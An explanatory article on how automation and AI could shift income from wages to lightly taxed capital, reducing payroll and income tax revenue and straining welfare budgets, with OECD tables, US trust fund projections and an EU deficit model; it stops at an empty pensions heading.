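# How automation could change the funding of public welfare and governments' ability to notice crises

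## How wages pay for public welfare

Welfare spending is the public money that pays for pensions, health care, education, care and income support. In rich countries, much of it comes from taxes that employers withhold from wages for the government. Automation is the use of machines or software, including AI, for tasks that people did before. It could shrink the labor share, which is the part of national income that workers receive as pay, and enlarge the capital share, which goes to the owners of companies, land and buildings. Governments that rely on taxing wages would then need other sources of revenue. They might also have less information about some people, because officials can see from the payroll system who has work and what it pays.

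How far any of this matters depends on how much public money comes from wages in the first place, and through which taxes.

### Five taxes and what they rest on

Every tax has a base: the income, spending or property on which the government charges it.

Income tax falls on what a person receives in a year, usually at rates that rise with income. For most people that means wages, but the tax also covers capital income, which comes from owning things and includes dividends, interest, rent, and capital gains (the profit on selling an asset for more than it cost). Someone who lives on income from shares still pays income tax without a job, though many countries tax capital income more lightly than wages. An employee who is laid off mostly stops paying. Because the rates rise with income, high earners pay a much larger share of the tax than their share of taxpayers. RAND, a US nonprofit research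 institute, cites tax data for 2021 in which the top 10 percent of earners paid 76 percent of federal individual income tax, or roughly a third of all federal revenue.

Payroll taxes, called social contributions in much of Europe and National Insurance in Britain, have the closest tie to work because they fall on little besides earnings from work. In the US, the employer and the worker each owe the federal government 7.65 cents on each dollar of pay below a yearly ceiling. RAND points out that employers owe no such tax on software, robots or AI systems. When a machine takes over a job, the government stops collecting payroll tax on that salary.

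Taxes on consumption depend on wages indirectly. The most common is value added tax (VAT), which 37 of the 38 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, levy in some form. Each business charges VAT on what it sells and claims back the VAT on what it buys, so the final customer bears the cost. The United States is the exception and relies on state and local sales taxes instead. People without wages still buy food with savings or benefits, so this revenue does not stop when a job ends. It does fall if many jobs end at once, because most households rely on labor income to support their consumption, as Price and Suresh (2026) observe in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*.

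Unlike taxes on wages, corporate income tax can bring in more revenue when companies automate, at least at first. Companies pay it on their profit, after subtracting wages and other costs. If a firm replaces a $50,000 salary with software that costs $20,000 a year, and its prices stay the same, its taxable profit rises by $30,000. But corporate income tax is a small and volatile source of revenue. Across the OECD, it brought in 11.3 percent of tax revenue in 2007, 9.0 percent in 2010 and 12.0 percent in 2022. US federal corporate receipts fell by about $70 billion in fiscal 2026, to $381 billion. UA.News' *US budget deficit rises to nearly $2 trillion in fiscal year 2026* (2026), citing the broadcaster CNBC, links the drop to the previous year's tax cuts.

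Local governments usually collect property tax, a charge on land and buildings. It depends least on anyone working. Companies pay it too, on offices, warehouses and often machinery. Transformer's article *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, which draws on the accounting professor Bret Bogenschneider, wrongly lists property tax among the things only humans pay, and a reader corrected this in the comments.

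### Who raises what

The OECD sorts every member's taxes under the same headings and counts all levels of government together, so its figures are the best for comparing countries. In the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), 2023 is the latest year with final figures for every member.

| Share of total tax revenue, 2023 (percent) | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | OECD average |
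|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 40.0 | 30.2 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| Social contributions | 23.5 | 19.1 | 38.4 | 25.5 |
| Corporate income tax | 8.6 | 9.7 | 6.0 | 11.9 |
| Consumption taxes | 16.6 | 30.2 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| Property taxes | 11.3 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| *Income tax plus contributions* | *63.5* | *49.3* | *64.8* | *49.2* |
| *All taxes as a share of GDP* | *25.6* | *35.0* | *37.3* | *33.7* |

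Personal income tax and social contributions bring in about half of all tax in Britain and in the average OECD country, and nearly two-thirds in the United States and Germany. Britain also relies on VAT, which the United States does not have. Transformer puts the share from income tax and National Insurance in Britain at 42 percent in 2024/25, but the OECD figure of about half is safer for comparing countries because it uses the same definitions for each.

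The US federal government alone depends on individuals much more heavily than the table suggests, because property and sales taxes go to states and localities. The Treasury Department (2025) recorded $5,235 billion of federal receipts for fiscal 2025. Individual income tax supplied $2,656 billion and social insurance taxes, almost all of them payroll taxes, supplied $1,748 billion, which together made up 84 percent of the total. In the twelve months to June 2026 the share was 85 percent, based on the Joint Economic Committee's *June 2026 Fiscal Update* (2026), mostly because corporate receipts had dropped.

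That 84 percent, which RAND also reports for 2024, is often misused. Price and Suresh, in the summary of their RAND report, describe all of it as collected from labor income, and Transformer calls it tax on workers. But it includes the individual income tax that people pay on dividends, interest, rent and capital gains. The RAND brief on the same research excludes those taxes and puts taxes on labor at about 65 percent of federal revenue. So 84 percent is the share the federal government collects from people rather than companies, and 65 percent is the share at stake when jobs are lost. The income tax row in the table above also includes tax on capital income, so in every country the share that comes from wages is lower than the sum in italics.

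This dependence on wages has grown. According to RAND, businesses and individuals each supplied about half of US federal taxes in 1950. Across the OECD, social contributions rose from 4.5 percent of GDP in 1965 to 8.8 percent in 2023. The average tax take reached a record 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024. The OECD (2025) attributes the rise largely to labor taxes, which governments raised in response to short- and long-term spending pressures. In 2025, according to the OECD, income tax and social contributions, minus any cash benefits, took 35.1 percent of the cost of employing a single worker on the average wage. That share rose most in Britain, partly because the government raised employers' contributions.

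OECD's *Tax revenue context* shows that poorer countries raise, on average, over half of their tax from goods and services. They also collect less tax overall, about 13 percent of GDP in low-income countries compared with 31 percent in high-income ones. Falling wages would reduce poorer countries' tax revenue mainly by reducing consumer spending.

### Earmarked contributions and general taxation

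Two countries that tax wages equally heavily can face very different risks, depending on how the law lets them spend the money. Some benefits are funded by earmarked contributions, with payroll tax going into a fund that may be spent on only one purpose. US Social Security works this way. German state pensions mostly do too, with current workers and employers paying for current pensioners and the federal budget topping up the total. Other benefits are funded by general taxation, which pools revenue from income tax, VAT, corporate tax and other taxes. Britain's National Health Service is funded mainly this way. Australia and New Zealand have no social contributions and also pay for their public pensions from general taxation.

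Governments usually fund insurance-type benefits with earmarked taxes. The OECD reports that contributions and other earmarked taxes covered more than 90 percent of their cost in 2023 in 27 of the 35 OECD countries with full data.

Benefits funded by contributions are more exposed to falling wages than benefits paid from general taxation. As a rough illustration, suppose wages fall by a tenth across the economy and profits rise by the same amount of money. A fund that relies on a flat contribution from wages loses a tenth of its income and gains nothing from the higher profits. A general budget with the British mix of taxes loses something like 5 percent directly, or more if the losses fall on high earners, and recovers part of that through corporate tax. Parliament can also move money from roads to hospitals without creating a new tax, but a pension fund has no other spending to draw on.

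The difference is one of degree, though. Denmark levies almost no social contributions, but it raises 57.2 percent of its tax revenue from personal income tax, compared with 42.6 percent in Australia. A good part of that income tax must come from wages, so Denmark's tax-funded hospitals still depend on people having jobs. Earmarked funding also doesn't have to come from wages. France sends 55.3 percent of its tax revenue to social security funds, but social contributions make up only 33.2 percent of that revenue, and other taxes fill the gap.

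Social Security shows the effects of strict earmarking. US law keeps its two trust funds separate, a large one for retired people and survivors and a small one for disabled people. Payroll taxes go into the funds, which pay benefits and hold any surplus in reserve. The program's costs have exceeded its tax income since 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026), and its reserves have been shrinking since they peaked at $2.91 trillion in 2020.

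The latest official date for the end of the old-age fund's reserves is the fourth quarter of 2032, in the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *A Message to the Public* (2026). The fund would not close on that day, because payroll taxes would keep arriving. But it can pay out only what it has, and the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) estimates that continuing income would cover 78 percent of benefits. Under current law, then, payments would fall by 22 percent: on average, a retired person due $2,000 a month would get $1,560. No official has to decide this. It happens unless Congress passes a law to stop it, by raising the tax, trimming benefits in some other way or bringing in money from the general budget. (The year 2034 also appears in news reports. It is the date for the two funds combined, which would take a change in the law.)

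Automation did not cause this shortfall. The trustees' forecast worsened in 2026 chiefly because of new assumptions about population, including lower birth rates, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026). The same analysis puts the gap over 75 years at 4.42 percent of taxable wages, the largest in nearly half a century. The government would need that extra share of wages, starting now, to pay the promised benefits. If taxable wages shrink while promised benefits stay the same, the percentage will rise, whatever happens to birth rates.

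Any rescue of public welfare from the general budget would begin with the government already in deficit. In fiscal 2026 the US government spent $7.4 trillion and took in $5.4 trillion, and Social Security and Medicare (health insurance for older people) accounted for $2.7 trillion of the spending. The Business Times' *US posts US$1.99 trillion budget gap for 2026 on spending rise* (2026) reports that the deficit was roughly 6 percent of GDP, which is unusually high for a time of relatively low unemployment.

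### What the payroll shows

Wages also give governments information. Political scientists use the term state capacity for a government's practical ability to raise money, gather information and carry out its decisions, and payroll taxation involves all three. An employer calculates the tax on each person's pay, withholds it, sends it to the government, and reports whose pay it was. The money and the records are sent somewhat separately. US employers send income tax and payroll tax together, and the Treasury first divides the total between the two by estimate and corrects the division later, as the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) explains. The named records of who earned what follow in separate reports.

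This routine gives a government a list of most people with jobs, their employers and their pay, which it would otherwise have to ask for. It needs the list to work out pensions and unemployment benefits. Names dropping off the list can also be a warning sign. Other taxes reveal much less about individuals. A supermarket's VAT return doesn't include its customers' names, and a company's tax return gives the profit of the whole firm.

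People get income from working or from owning things. Governments tax some of it to pay for pensions, hospitals and benefits, and collecting the tax gives them information about who is earning and who has stopped. Officials and politicians may or may not respond to what they learn. Automation affects income first. Its later effects on tax revenue, public welfare and the government's ability to notice and respond to lost income depend on which taxes a country uses, what it has promised to pay for, and how it finds out that someone's pay has stopped.

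## How automation moves income to less-taxed capital

When a machine takes over a job, the money that paid the worker goes to someone else, and the government often taxes that person at a different rate. How much revenue it loses depends on who gets the money.

The $50,000 job from the earlier example, which software can do for $20,000 a year, would cost a US employer $53,825 a year including the employer's half of the payroll tax. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, put the average income tax rate of the lower 95 percent of earners at about 10 percent. At that rate, the federal government collects $12,650 a year from the job in income tax and both halves of the payroll tax. An employer that buys the software instead saves $33,825 a year.

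The employer can keep the money as profit. The 21 percent corporate tax then brings in about $7,100, and shareholders may pay more tax later on dividends or on the sale of their shares. An employer with strong rivals may have to cut its prices instead, and the government then collects nothing from the money until customers spend it and it becomes someone else's pay or profit. Or the employer may hire other staff or raise pay, and the government taxes the money as wages again. The company that sold the software, which may be in another country, can use its $20,000 in any of these ways.

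In RAND's analysis, the outcome depends largely on the price of AI. If a few companies control the best systems, they can charge far more than the systems cost to run, and much of the saving from automation becomes their profit. If competition pushes the price of AI down to its cost, firms that use it have to lower their prices. A general fall in prices would reduce tax receipts in dollars but not the government's debt.

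If all $53,825 became fully taxable US profit, corporate tax alone would raise about $11,300, close to the $12,650. So the government loses much less from the corporate tax rate itself than from the deductions, delays and exemptions that keep companies and their owners from paying tax on profits.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists often analyze automation with a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed from earlier work by Joseph Zeira. The model treats production as a list of tasks, and firms assign each one to workers or machines, whichever cost less. The tasks are ordered by machines' advantage over workers, starting with the greatest. Machines do the tasks up to some point in the list, and people do the rest. Automation moves that point further along the list.

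The first result is displacement, in which machines take over workers' tasks and the pay for those tasks goes to the machines' owners. This lowers labor's share of income and, by itself, also reduces employment and wages.

Automation also makes production cheaper, so firms can sell more and need more of the work that people still do. This is called the productivity effect. Cash machines are the usual example. Each bank branch came to need fewer tellers, but banks opened enough new branches to make up for the lost jobs, according to Watson's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, a reply to Acemoglu and colleagues published by the Tax Foundation, a US think tank. The more money a machine saves, the larger the effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that are barely cheaper than the workers they replace "so-so automation". Such a machine adds almost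 nothing to output, yet it displaces as many workers as a much more productive one would.

Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, and these push the labor share back up. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the four decades after the Second World War had less automation and more of this kind of innovation than recent decades.

Higher productivity can raise wages without raising labor's share of income. In a model fitted to the European Union in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026), automation raises wages if investors supply all the capital firms want and lowers them if the capital stock is fixed. Labor's share of income falls in both cases. Where wages rise, governments collect more tax from them, but this revenue grows more slowly than the economy.

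Researchers disagree about whether the labor share has fallen much so far. Acemoglu and colleagues report a drop in US nonfarm private businesses from 63 percent in 1980 to 56 percent in 2017. ITIF (2026), a US think tank that opposes shifting taxes onto capital, considers the US labor share relatively stable from the 1950s to 2023, when it moved largely between 57 and 64 percent. Part of the disagreement is about depreciation, the money owners must spend to replace worn-out equipment. Bastani and Waldenström (2024), in *AI, Automation and Taxation*, exclude it from income and find that labor shares in most OECD countries were about the same in 2021 as in 1995. The share fell in the United States and appears to have risen in France, Italy and Britain. They also find no consensus on what caused the changes, and automation is only one possible cause. Eric Zwick, an economist who commented on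 the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, thinks the evidence for trade and the move of production abroad is stronger.

### The arithmetic of a falling labor share

A short formula gives the effect on revenue. It needs effective tax rates, meaning the tax people and firms actually pay as a share of the income in question, after deductions and exemptions:

*revenue as a share of income = (labor rate × labor share) + (capital rate × capital share)*

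Suppose a country taxes labor income at 35 percent and capital income at 20 percent, and workers receive 60 percent of all income. Labor taxes then raise 21 percent of national income and capital taxes raise 8 percent, for a total of 29 percent. If automation lowers the labor share to 55 percent, labor taxes raise 19.25 percent and capital taxes raise 9 percent, for a total of 28.25 percent. The loss of 0.75 percent of national income equals the gap between the two tax rates (15 points) multiplied by the fall in the labor share (5 points).

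Automation normally also raises output. In this example, the economy has to grow by about 2.7 percent for the government to collect as much money as before. But growth can't bring revenue back to 29 percent of the economy unless the labor share recovers or the government raises a tax rate, for instance the rate on capital from 20 to about 21.7 percent. If the government's costs grow as fast as the economy, collecting the same amount of money as before is not enough.

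The loss is also limited. If wages disappeared altogether, this country would still collect 20 percent of its income in tax, and an economy 45 percent larger would raise as much money as before. This holds only if the government can actually collect 20 percent of capital income.

These rates are close to Europe's. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues calculate 37.0 percent on labor and 19.6 percent on capital for the EU as a whole in 2023. The formula also gives about the right total for the United States. Acemoglu and colleagues used rates of 25.5 percent on labor and 10 percent on capital income after depreciation, and got revenue of 18.6 percent of GDP, compared with the average of 18.7 percent that these taxes raised between 1981 and 2018. The formula covers only taxes on income, so it leaves out sales taxes, VAT and most property taxes.

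### What the United States takes from labor and capital

Top rates make the gap between taxes on wages and capital look larger than it is. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* lists 37 percent for wages, 21 percent for corporate profit and 23.8 percent for long-term capital gains. But the government can tax the same profit twice, first when the company earns it and again when a shareholder sells at a gain. A shareholder who pays the top rate on everything left after corporate tax loses about 40 percent of the profit to tax, slightly more than the top income tax rate on wages, though few owners pay close to that much.

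Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the effective tax rates on labor and capital. They put the rate on labor at 25.5 percent, combining payroll tax with average income tax and allowing for untaxed benefits such as employer health insurance. The rate rises to 33.5 percent if it includes the public benefits that people lose when they find work. For equipment and software, the capital most involved in automation, they estimated a rate of about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the tax law of 2017. More generous write-offs explain about half of the fall up to 2017.

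A write-off lets a company subtract the cost of a machine from its taxable profit. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and lasts ten years. If the company has to spread the deduction evenly over those years, it saves $2,100 in tax each year at the 21 percent rate, and the ten years of savings are worth about $16,200 today at 5 percent interest. If it can deduct the full cost at once, it saves $21,000 immediately. With an immediate deduction, the government in effect pays 21 percent of the machine's cost and later takes 21 percent of what the machine earns. If the investment just breaks even, these amounts cancel out in today's money, and the effective tax rate on it is zero.

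The 2017 law allowed these full write-offs for five years and then phased them out. The 2025 tax law restored them permanently and extended them to factories. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) gives the change in the marginal effective rate, which is the share of the return on an additional investment that is paid in tax over the investment's life. The figures include the taxes that shareholders and lenders pay. A negative rate means the government subsidizes the investment on balance.

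| Marginal effective tax rate on corporate investment (percent) | Before the 2025 law | After | After, if paid for with debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8 | 3.3 | -21.2 |
| Prepackaged software | 20.2 | 1.8 | -23.3 |
| Custom software | 13.3 | 1.8 | -23.3 |
| Research and development | -28.5 | -47.2 | -146.4 |
| Factory buildings | 23.5 | 1.8 | -23.3 |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 22.2 | 22.1 | 2.8 |

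Debt lowers the tax rates on capital because companies deduct the interest they pay, while most lenders, such as retirement accounts, owe no tax on it. Companies also get a tax credit for research on top of deducting its cost.

These marginal rates are the right ones for judging whether a company has a reason to buy a machine, but they shouldn't be used in the revenue formula, because governments also collect tax on old assets and on very profitable new ones. Even with an immediate write-off, a company still owes 21 percent on economic rent, the income above what is needed to make an investment worthwhile, such as monopoly profits on its software.

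*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) gives a better estimate for the revenue question, a 15 percent tax rate on capital income from AI. The paper uses a rate of about 10 percent for new investments that are just profitable enough to be worth making, and 28 percent for old assets and unusually high profits. The 28 percent combines the 21 percent corporate tax with a 9 percent tax on what shareholders have left. The paper assumes that half of the capital income from AI will be taxed at each rate, which gives 19 percent, and lowers this to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion. By comparison, the fifth of households with the highest incomes pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax.

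That makes the gap about 11 points where machines replace high earners. It could be close to zero for low-paid workers, who owe little income tax. Dynan and colleagues note that these workers' average income tax rate may even be below the rate on capital. Watson cites work by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman in which labor taxes were only slightly higher than capital taxes in 2018. With the 2020 paper's rates of 25.5 and 5 percent, the gap is 20.5 points. A five-point fall in the labor share would cost the US government about 0.5 percent of national income with the 11-point gap and about 1 percent with the 20.5-point gap, before counting any growth.

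### Does the gap encourage automation?

Taxes can also affect how much firms automate. When an employer spends $50,000 on a worker and labor tax takes 25.5 percent, the worker keeps about $37,000. The owner of a machine that does the same job keeps nearly all of the return. An employer may therefore choose a machine that is no better than the worker because it is taxed less. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the US tax system has caused too much of this kind of automation. In their model, the best tax rates are 18.22 percent on labor and 26.65 percent on capital, and moving to them from the rates of the 2010s would raise employment by 4.02 percent and the labor share by 0.78 percentage points. RAND similarly describes fast write-offs as an unintended subsidy for replacing workers, since the same deduction applies whether a system helps workers or displaces them.

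Watson rejects this reading of write-offs because companies already deduct wages from taxable profit in the year they pay them, and an immediate write-off treats machines the same way. This is correct for the company's profit tax. But the deduction doesn't remove the payroll and income tax on the wage, and no equivalent tax applies to the return on a machine. The difference between a taxed wage and a nearly untaxed return therefore remains, and it comes mostly from the taxes on labor.

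The size of the effect is also in doubt. Taxes on capital fall on the return, which is a small part of what software costs to use. Software loses about 23 percent of its value each year, according to the 2020 paper's figures, and its owner needs a return of roughly 4 percent on top. Cutting the tax on that 4 percent changes the yearly cost very little. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 write-offs lowered the cost of using business assets by 2.3 percent and will raise investment by about 1.4 percent.

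Zwick also argues that the best tax rate on capital depends on how strongly savers and investors respond to it. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the supply of capital rises by 0.65 percent when investors get to keep 1 percent more of their return, whereas an earlier study of write-offs found responses of 6 to 14 percent. If the true number is close to that, taxing capital more would drive away much of the investment, and the case for the 26.65 percent rate would no longer hold. Zwick cites research showing that when the government made write-offs more generous, firms that bought more equipment paid out more in wages, and employment in the places that benefited most stayed the same or rose. One study, however, found that such firms took on more skilled workers and cut unskilled ones.

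Lawrence Katz, an economist who also commented on the paper, adds that a country can lose jobs by automating too little. In France, automation increased employment in industries that compete with foreign producers, but not in other industries. On this evidence, the tax gap probably leads firms to choose machines in some borderline cases, but it is unlikely to be a main cause of automation. Much of what AI can now do is cheap enough that firms would buy it under any plausible tax rate.

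### Income that the tax never reaches

The formula assumes that all capital income enters the tax system, but some never does, and some does so only decades later.

In the United States, owners owe no tax on a rise in the value of their shares, called an unrealized gain, until they sell. If an owner dies without selling, the heirs can treat the value on that date as their purchase price, so no one ever pays income tax on the earlier increase. Dynan and colleagues estimate very roughly that delay and this rule at death together cut the effective tax rate on high earners' capital gains from 25.9 to 9 percent. If investors expect large profits from AI, share prices can rise long before the profits arrive, and the owners become much richer without owing tax on the gain. Still, Dynan and colleagues quote an estimate by Zachary Liscow, a law professor, that about 60 percent of the income of even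 the richest 0.1 percent is taxed, counting unrealized gains as income.

Some shareholders owe no personal tax on their gains. The share of corporate stock held directly by US households and the nonprofits that serve them fell from 58 percent in 1981 to 37 percent in 2018, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, who treat the rest as belonging to funds and accounts that owe no further tax. Many of these are retirement accounts, so ordinary workers get part of the benefit, but the government has fewer shareholders to tax when profits rise.

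Companies can also postpone tax by reinvesting. If an AI company spends its whole surplus on chips and deducts the cost at once, it has little or no profit to tax. Brookings, a US think tank, describes an extreme hypothetical in which AI systems run companies by themselves, put most of the surplus into more data centers and power plants, and generate hardly any tax. Companies would still owe the tax once they stopped expanding and their income exceeded their new spending.

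Tax revenue also depends on where the owners of capital live, especially in countries that use AI systems but do not own them. If a Portuguese firm replaces its accountants with software from a US company, part of the money that used to be Portuguese wages becomes profit in the United States. Portugal loses the tax on those wages, and it loses VAT because the owners spend their income elsewhere. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues point out that a country in this position also loses the tax on the capital income if countries tax such income where the owner lives.

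A company can also move profit abroad on paper, which is called profit shifting. For example, a software firm might register its patents and code with a subsidiary in a low-tax country. The parent company then pays the subsidiary to use them and deducts the payment, so the profit appears where the tax is low, although the customers and engineers are elsewhere. Dynan and colleagues think that digital businesses may be especially well placed to do this. A license for an AI model can belong to a subsidiary almost anywhere, whereas a factory is hard to move. Governments already lose revenue this way, and how much more they would lose as AI profits grow is uncertain. Dynan and colleagues take four points off their capital tax rate for evasion, but that figure is an assumption.

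Finally, some of the gains never become anyone's income. A couple who would have paid a lawyer $2,000 to write their wills might use a free chatbot instead. The lawyer earns $2,000 less and pays less tax. The couple are better off, but governments do not tax the value of a free service. If the couple spend the $2,000 on a holiday, most of it becomes taxable pay and profit for someone else. If they instead work fewer hours because they need less money, their own taxable income falls too.

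### When the gains go to high earners

Automation may also change how wages are divided among workers. Under a progressive income tax, with rates that rise with income, this can increase revenue even if total wages do not rise.

Suppose $10,000 of yearly pay moves from a single person earning $60,000 to another earning $400,000. The first paid 12 percent income tax on that money and the second pays 35 percent, so the government collects $2,300 more in income tax. But it loses $1,240 in Social Security payroll tax, which is 12.4 percent counting the employer's and worker's shares, because the second person already earns more than the ceiling on that tax. The government still gains about $1,060 overall, though the Social Security trust funds lose $1,240 because the extra income tax goes into the general budget. Greater inequality in pay could therefore improve the federal budget as a whole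 while making the old-age fund run short sooner.

Dynan and colleagues consider a scenario in which all the gains from AI go to the top fifth of households. They tax the extra income at that group's average rate of 25.9 percent, rather than the 20.6 percent average for all households, so federal revenue rises more than it would if the same growth raised everyone's income proportionally. But if those households receive the gains as profits and rising share prices, the 15 percent capital rate applies, and the government collects less than it would under proportional growth.

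AI could also make pay more equal. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, find that this change would by itself reduce tax revenue, and TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) reproduces their findings. Some early evidence supports the possibility of more equal pay. Bastani and Waldenström describe a study in which an AI tool helped customer support staff solve 14 percent more problems per hour, with almost all of the gain among inexperienced and less skilled workers. RAND expects AI to displace well-paid professionals before it reaches lower-wage occupations. If it does, the progressive income tax will make the revenue loss larger, because high earners pay most of that tax.

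## How automation changes the cost of services and benefits

If automation makes tax revenue grow more slowly than the economy, a government can still balance its budget by letting its spending grow more slowly too. How easily it can do that depends on what it pays for. Teachers and nurses become more expensive as wages rise in other jobs. Pensions often rise only with prices or wages, so they take up a smaller share of a growing economy. People who lose their jobs to machines may start to need benefits.

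### The Baumol effect

Suppose a furniture worker makes 10 chairs a day, a teacher teaches one class, and both earn $200 a day. New machines then let the furniture worker make 20 chairs, and factory pay rises to $300 a day. The school has to pay about $300 as well, or its teachers will leave for the factory. But the teacher still teaches one class. A day of teaching used to cost as much as the labor in 10 chairs and now costs as much as the labor in 20.

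Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who expected in 1967 that city budgets would keep rising because schools and hospitals can do little to raise productivity. The country in the example could pay for all its lessons and still have more chairs than before, but its government needs 50 percent more money for the same lesson.

AI would raise the cost of public services if it raised wages and left schools and hospitals more dependent on human work than other employers. Bastani and colleagues cite Swedish research finding that AI had less potential to raise efficiency in welfare services than in the rest of the economy, although the gap narrowed between 2013 and 2022. Governments can limit the cost by holding down pay in occupations where they are the main employer, but this may leave posts unfilled.

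### A model of the deficit

In November 2026, Bastani and colleagues estimated how automation would affect government budgets in the EU. Their model divides the economy into public services (public administration, defense, education, health and social work) and a private sector that contains everything else. Judging by how workers and owners of capital shared income in 2023, machines did about 54 percent of the tasks in the private sector and 22 percent in public services.

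The model tracks the primary deficit, which is government spending minus revenue, leaving out interest on debt. It measures the deficit as a share of value added, the income that production generates, which is about a tenth smaller than GDP:

*deficit = services share − (labor rate × labor share) − (capital rate × capital share) − (consumption rate × private consumption share) − everything else*

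| Term | What it covers | EU, 2023 (percent of value added) |
|---|---|---|
| Services share | Spending on public services | 18.3 |
| Labor rate × labor share | Tax of 37.0 percent on labor income, which is 51.9 percent of value added | 19.2 |
| Capital rate × capital share | Tax of 19.6 percent on capital income, which is 48.1 percent | 9.4 |
| Consumption rate × private consumption share | Tax of 19.6 percent on private consumption, which is 81.7 percent | 16.0 |
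| Everything else | Other taxes, minus pensions, other cash benefits and remaining spending | Constant |

The three taxes raise far more than public services cost, and the difference pays for pensions and the other items in the last row. The consumption tax figure is too high because the model taxes all private output. Using a rate that matches actual revenue changes the main result by only about 0.01 points.

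With tax rates fixed, the deficit can change only if the services share or the labor share changes:

*change in deficit = (1 + consumption rate) × change in services share − (labor rate − capital rate) × change in labor share*

Households pay consumption tax on what they buy but not on public services. When a euro of spending shifts from shops to public schools, the government therefore spends the euro and loses about 20 cents in consumption tax.

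In the benchmark scenario, which is an illustration and not a forecast, machines take over another 5 percentage points of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5 points in public services. At first, each of these tasks costs 20 percent less than when a worker does it. That is a cautious figure compared with the 27 percent average saving in studies of AI tools, though people in those studies worked with the AI and did not lose their tasks to it. One estimate cited in the paper is that companies' labor share worldwide fell by about 5 points between 1975 and 2012, so the benchmark roughly repeats that whole decline.

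As private firms' costs fall, they compete for a fixed number of workers, and wages rise by 2.8 percent. Public services have to match the raise, but machines now do more of their work too, so the cost of a given service rises by only 1.5 percent. The economy uses 23 percent more capital, and most of the additional income goes to owners of capital.

### Should services grow with the economy?

The effect on the deficit depends on how many services the government provides. Bastani and colleagues compare two rules. Under the first, the government provides as much as households would choose if they paid for the services themselves. Under the second, it keeps the number of school places, operations and hours of care fixed.

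If the provision of services follows demand, output grows by 12.3 percent and the deficit rises by 0.87 points. People want more education and health care as they get richer, and they cut back only a little when these become more expensive. If services become 10 percent more expensive relative to other goods, people want about 6 percent less of them relative to those goods. The quantity of services grows by 11.3 percent and spending on them by about 13 percent, while revenue from taxes on labor and capital income grows by only about 9 percent.

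This lag in revenue causes nearly all of the increase in the deficit. The labor share falls by about 4.5 points and the gap between the two tax rates is 17.4 points, which together account for 0.79 points of the 0.87-point increase. The Baumol effect adds only 0.09 (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). It would matter more if people wanted to spend a growing share of their income on health as they got richer, as Americans have done. The total increase is about two-thirds of the extra spending that the EU expects from population aging between 2022 and 2070.

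If the government freezes the amount of services it provides, the deficit falls by 1.54 points. Spending on services rises by only 1.5 percent, because each service costs more, while output grows by 14 percent. Service spending therefore falls by about 2 points as a share of the economy, which more than covers the lag in revenue. Private consumption rises by 17 percent, but patients get no more operations than before.

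The direction is the same for larger and smaller amounts of automation.

| Additional tasks automated, private / public (percentage points) | Change in deficit if services follow demand (points) | Change in deficit if services are frozen (points) | Growth in services that leaves the deficit unchanged (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0.5 | +0.17 | −0.31 | 1.3 |
| 5 / 2.5 | +0.87 | −1.54 | 7.3 |
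| 10 / 5 | +1.77 | −3.11 | 16.6 |

The last column shows that governments can improve services without new taxes, though more slowly than people would like. Bastani and colleagues do not predict what governments will do, but the American record suggests something closer to following demand. According to Dynan and colleagues, federal spending on nondefense programs that Congress funds each year, such as education, transport and research, has shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades. They add that the median American's income, after inflation, is more than 50 percent higher than half a century ago, and that there is still little public support for higher taxes or lower benefits.

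In the EU benchmark, automating public services faster slightly increases the deficit if services follow demand. With 5 points of automation in the private sector, the deficit rises by 0.83 points if public services do not automate and by 0.92 points if they keep pace. Services become cheaper to provide, but the additional automation leaves total wages unchanged, so all the income it generates goes to capital, which is taxed more lightly. Demand for services also grows with the economy. AI that makes teachers or doctors more productive without taking over their tasks lowers the deficit whether or not services follow demand.

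### Differences between countries and owners

In every EU country, the deficit rises if services follow demand and falls if the government freezes them. In the benchmark case, the increase ranges from 0.41 points in Luxembourg to 1.43 in Slovakia, with France at 0.59 and Germany at 0.86. Most of the variation comes from the gap between the tax rates on labor and capital, which is 29 points in Slovakia and about 7 in Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The size of the public sector explains much less of it.

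The ranking depends partly on how statisticians classify the income of the self-employed. Greece has the second-largest increase when all of that income counts as capital income, but falls to twenty-third place when two-thirds of it counts as labor income.

The results so far assume that EU residents own all the capital. If foreign investors instead own everything that automation adds, and countries tax capital income where the owner lives, the deficit rises by 2.9 points whether services follow demand or are frozen. Residents then gain only the 2.8 percent increase in wages, so they want hardly any more services. Freezing services no longer helps because their share of the economy falls by about the same amount either way. If countries tax the income where the capital is used, the deficit rises by 0.8 points when services follow demand and by 0.2 when they are frozen. Foreign ownership is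 probably more realistic than the benchmark because the EU buys much of its AI from abroad, though full foreign ownership of the new capital is an extreme assumption.

The Baumol effect can also reverse. If firms cannot add capital, which may be closer to the truth in the short run, displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, wages fall by 9 to 10 percent, and nurses and teachers cost less to employ. The deficit still rises by 0.47 points if services follow demand, because income moves from labor to capital.

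### Pensions and other cash benefits

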